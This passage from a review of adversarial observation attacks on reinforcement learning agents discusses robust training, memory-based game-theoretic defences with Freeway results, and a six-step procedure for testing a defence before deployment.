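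Panda and Guo report shorter paths and more conflict-free flights than with existing robust methods. But they measure how well a policy copes by the difference between its value estimates for attacked observations and the ordinary policy's estimates for clean ones. A drone under a real attack would have only the attacked observations, so it would need a substitute for this measure.

They also claim to prove that the system is "antifragile", meaning that attacks improve its performance. They show that a lower bound on the return rises and conclude that the return rises too. That doesn't follow, because the return can stay the same or fall while remaining above a rising bound.

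Another approach tries to train a single policy that loses less performance when there is no attack. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* adjusts the strength of the training attack to the agent's current state, so that the task always stays solvable. The paper reports that, with intermediate settings, this preserves clean performance and protects against a wide range of attack strengths better than training with a fixed or randomly chosen strength. If that holds more widely, there would be less to gain from switching.

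### Agents that remember

Memory can help an agent work out the true state within a single episode. Suppose an attacker can make states 1 and 2 look alike but can't disguise state 3, which always leads to state 1. After seeing state 3, an agent with memory can infer that it is in state 1 whatever the next observation shows, which it couldn't do from that observation alone.

In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) calculated how much such memory is worth when the attacker has memory too. They treat the task as a game between agent and attacker. Their algorithm computes upper and lower bounds on the return the agent can guarantee, and narrows the gap until it is small enough. The result depends on the starting state, because they prove that sometimes no single policy is best from every starting state, even with memory.

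In the Freeway test, the agent starts from one of two screens that the attacker can make look alike, then makes 12 decisions. The agent's value, its expected discounted return, is 0.857 without an attacker. With an attacker, it is 0.759 when neither side has memory and 0.817 when both do. Giving both sides memory therefore recovers about 59 per cent of the loss. From Freeway's standard start, the attacker has no effect, because the best sequence of actions doesn't depend on what the agent observes.

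The agent can also end up worse off when both it and the attacker have memory. In a small game that Kaplowitz and colleagues constructed, the agent's value falls from 0.25 to 0 when both players gain memory, because the attacker can then choose its false reports according to the agent's earlier action. The attacker's memory causes the loss, since an agent that chooses optimally can always ignore its own. A defence may therefore look better than it is when tested against an attacker without memory.

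This method measures the value of memory, but it isn't a defence ready for use. On randomly generated games, every two extra steps multiply the computing time by about 20 to 30, and a game with ten steps took 2,200 seconds and 8.6 gigabytes of memory. Kaplowitz and colleagues suggest using neural networks for larger problems, though this would give up the guarantee. They don't report how much reward the agent with memory would earn without an attack, so it is unknown how much reward the defence loses when nobody attacks.

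### How to test a defence before using it

Mohan and colleagues recommend checking how a defence affects clean performance and testing it in more than one environment. The procedure below draws on that advice and on the problems described in earlier sections.

1. **Run clean episodes first.** Measure C₀ and C₁ from the same starting conditions. This can rule out a defence before anyone computes an attack. For example, averaging removes about 46 per cent of the SAC driver's return on Highway. If it does so in clean episodes too, and the lowest possible return is zero, it can't pay on average unless attackers strike at least 46 per cent of episodes, however strong their attacks are.

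2. **Set thresholds from clean data.** Choose a detector's alarm threshold on one set of clean episodes and check it on another. Include landings, lane changes and other sudden but normal events.

3. **Record false alarms and delay.** Count the false alarms per episode and the longest unbroken run of them. Feed the filter a steadily changing number and a sudden jump, and measure how many steps late its output is.

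4. **Measure both returns under attack.** Use several attacks, including a learned one and an adaptive one, and take the lowest return as A₀ without the defence and as A₁ with it. If real attacks are likely to be intermittent, test those as well. The software of Gu and colleagues can disturb an agent at fixed or random intervals.

5. **Calculate the break-even share.** Do this for the average return and for a tail measure chosen before the test, with enough episodes to estimate the tail. Count crashes separately if the reward understates their harm.

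6. **Repeat the test with other networks and in at least one other environment.** Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 PPO agents with each method and showed the median, the quartiles and the extremes. A similar spread for C and B would show how far to trust the break-even share. If B is 30 but C varies between 2 and 6 from one network to another, the break-even share varies between 6 and 17 per cent.
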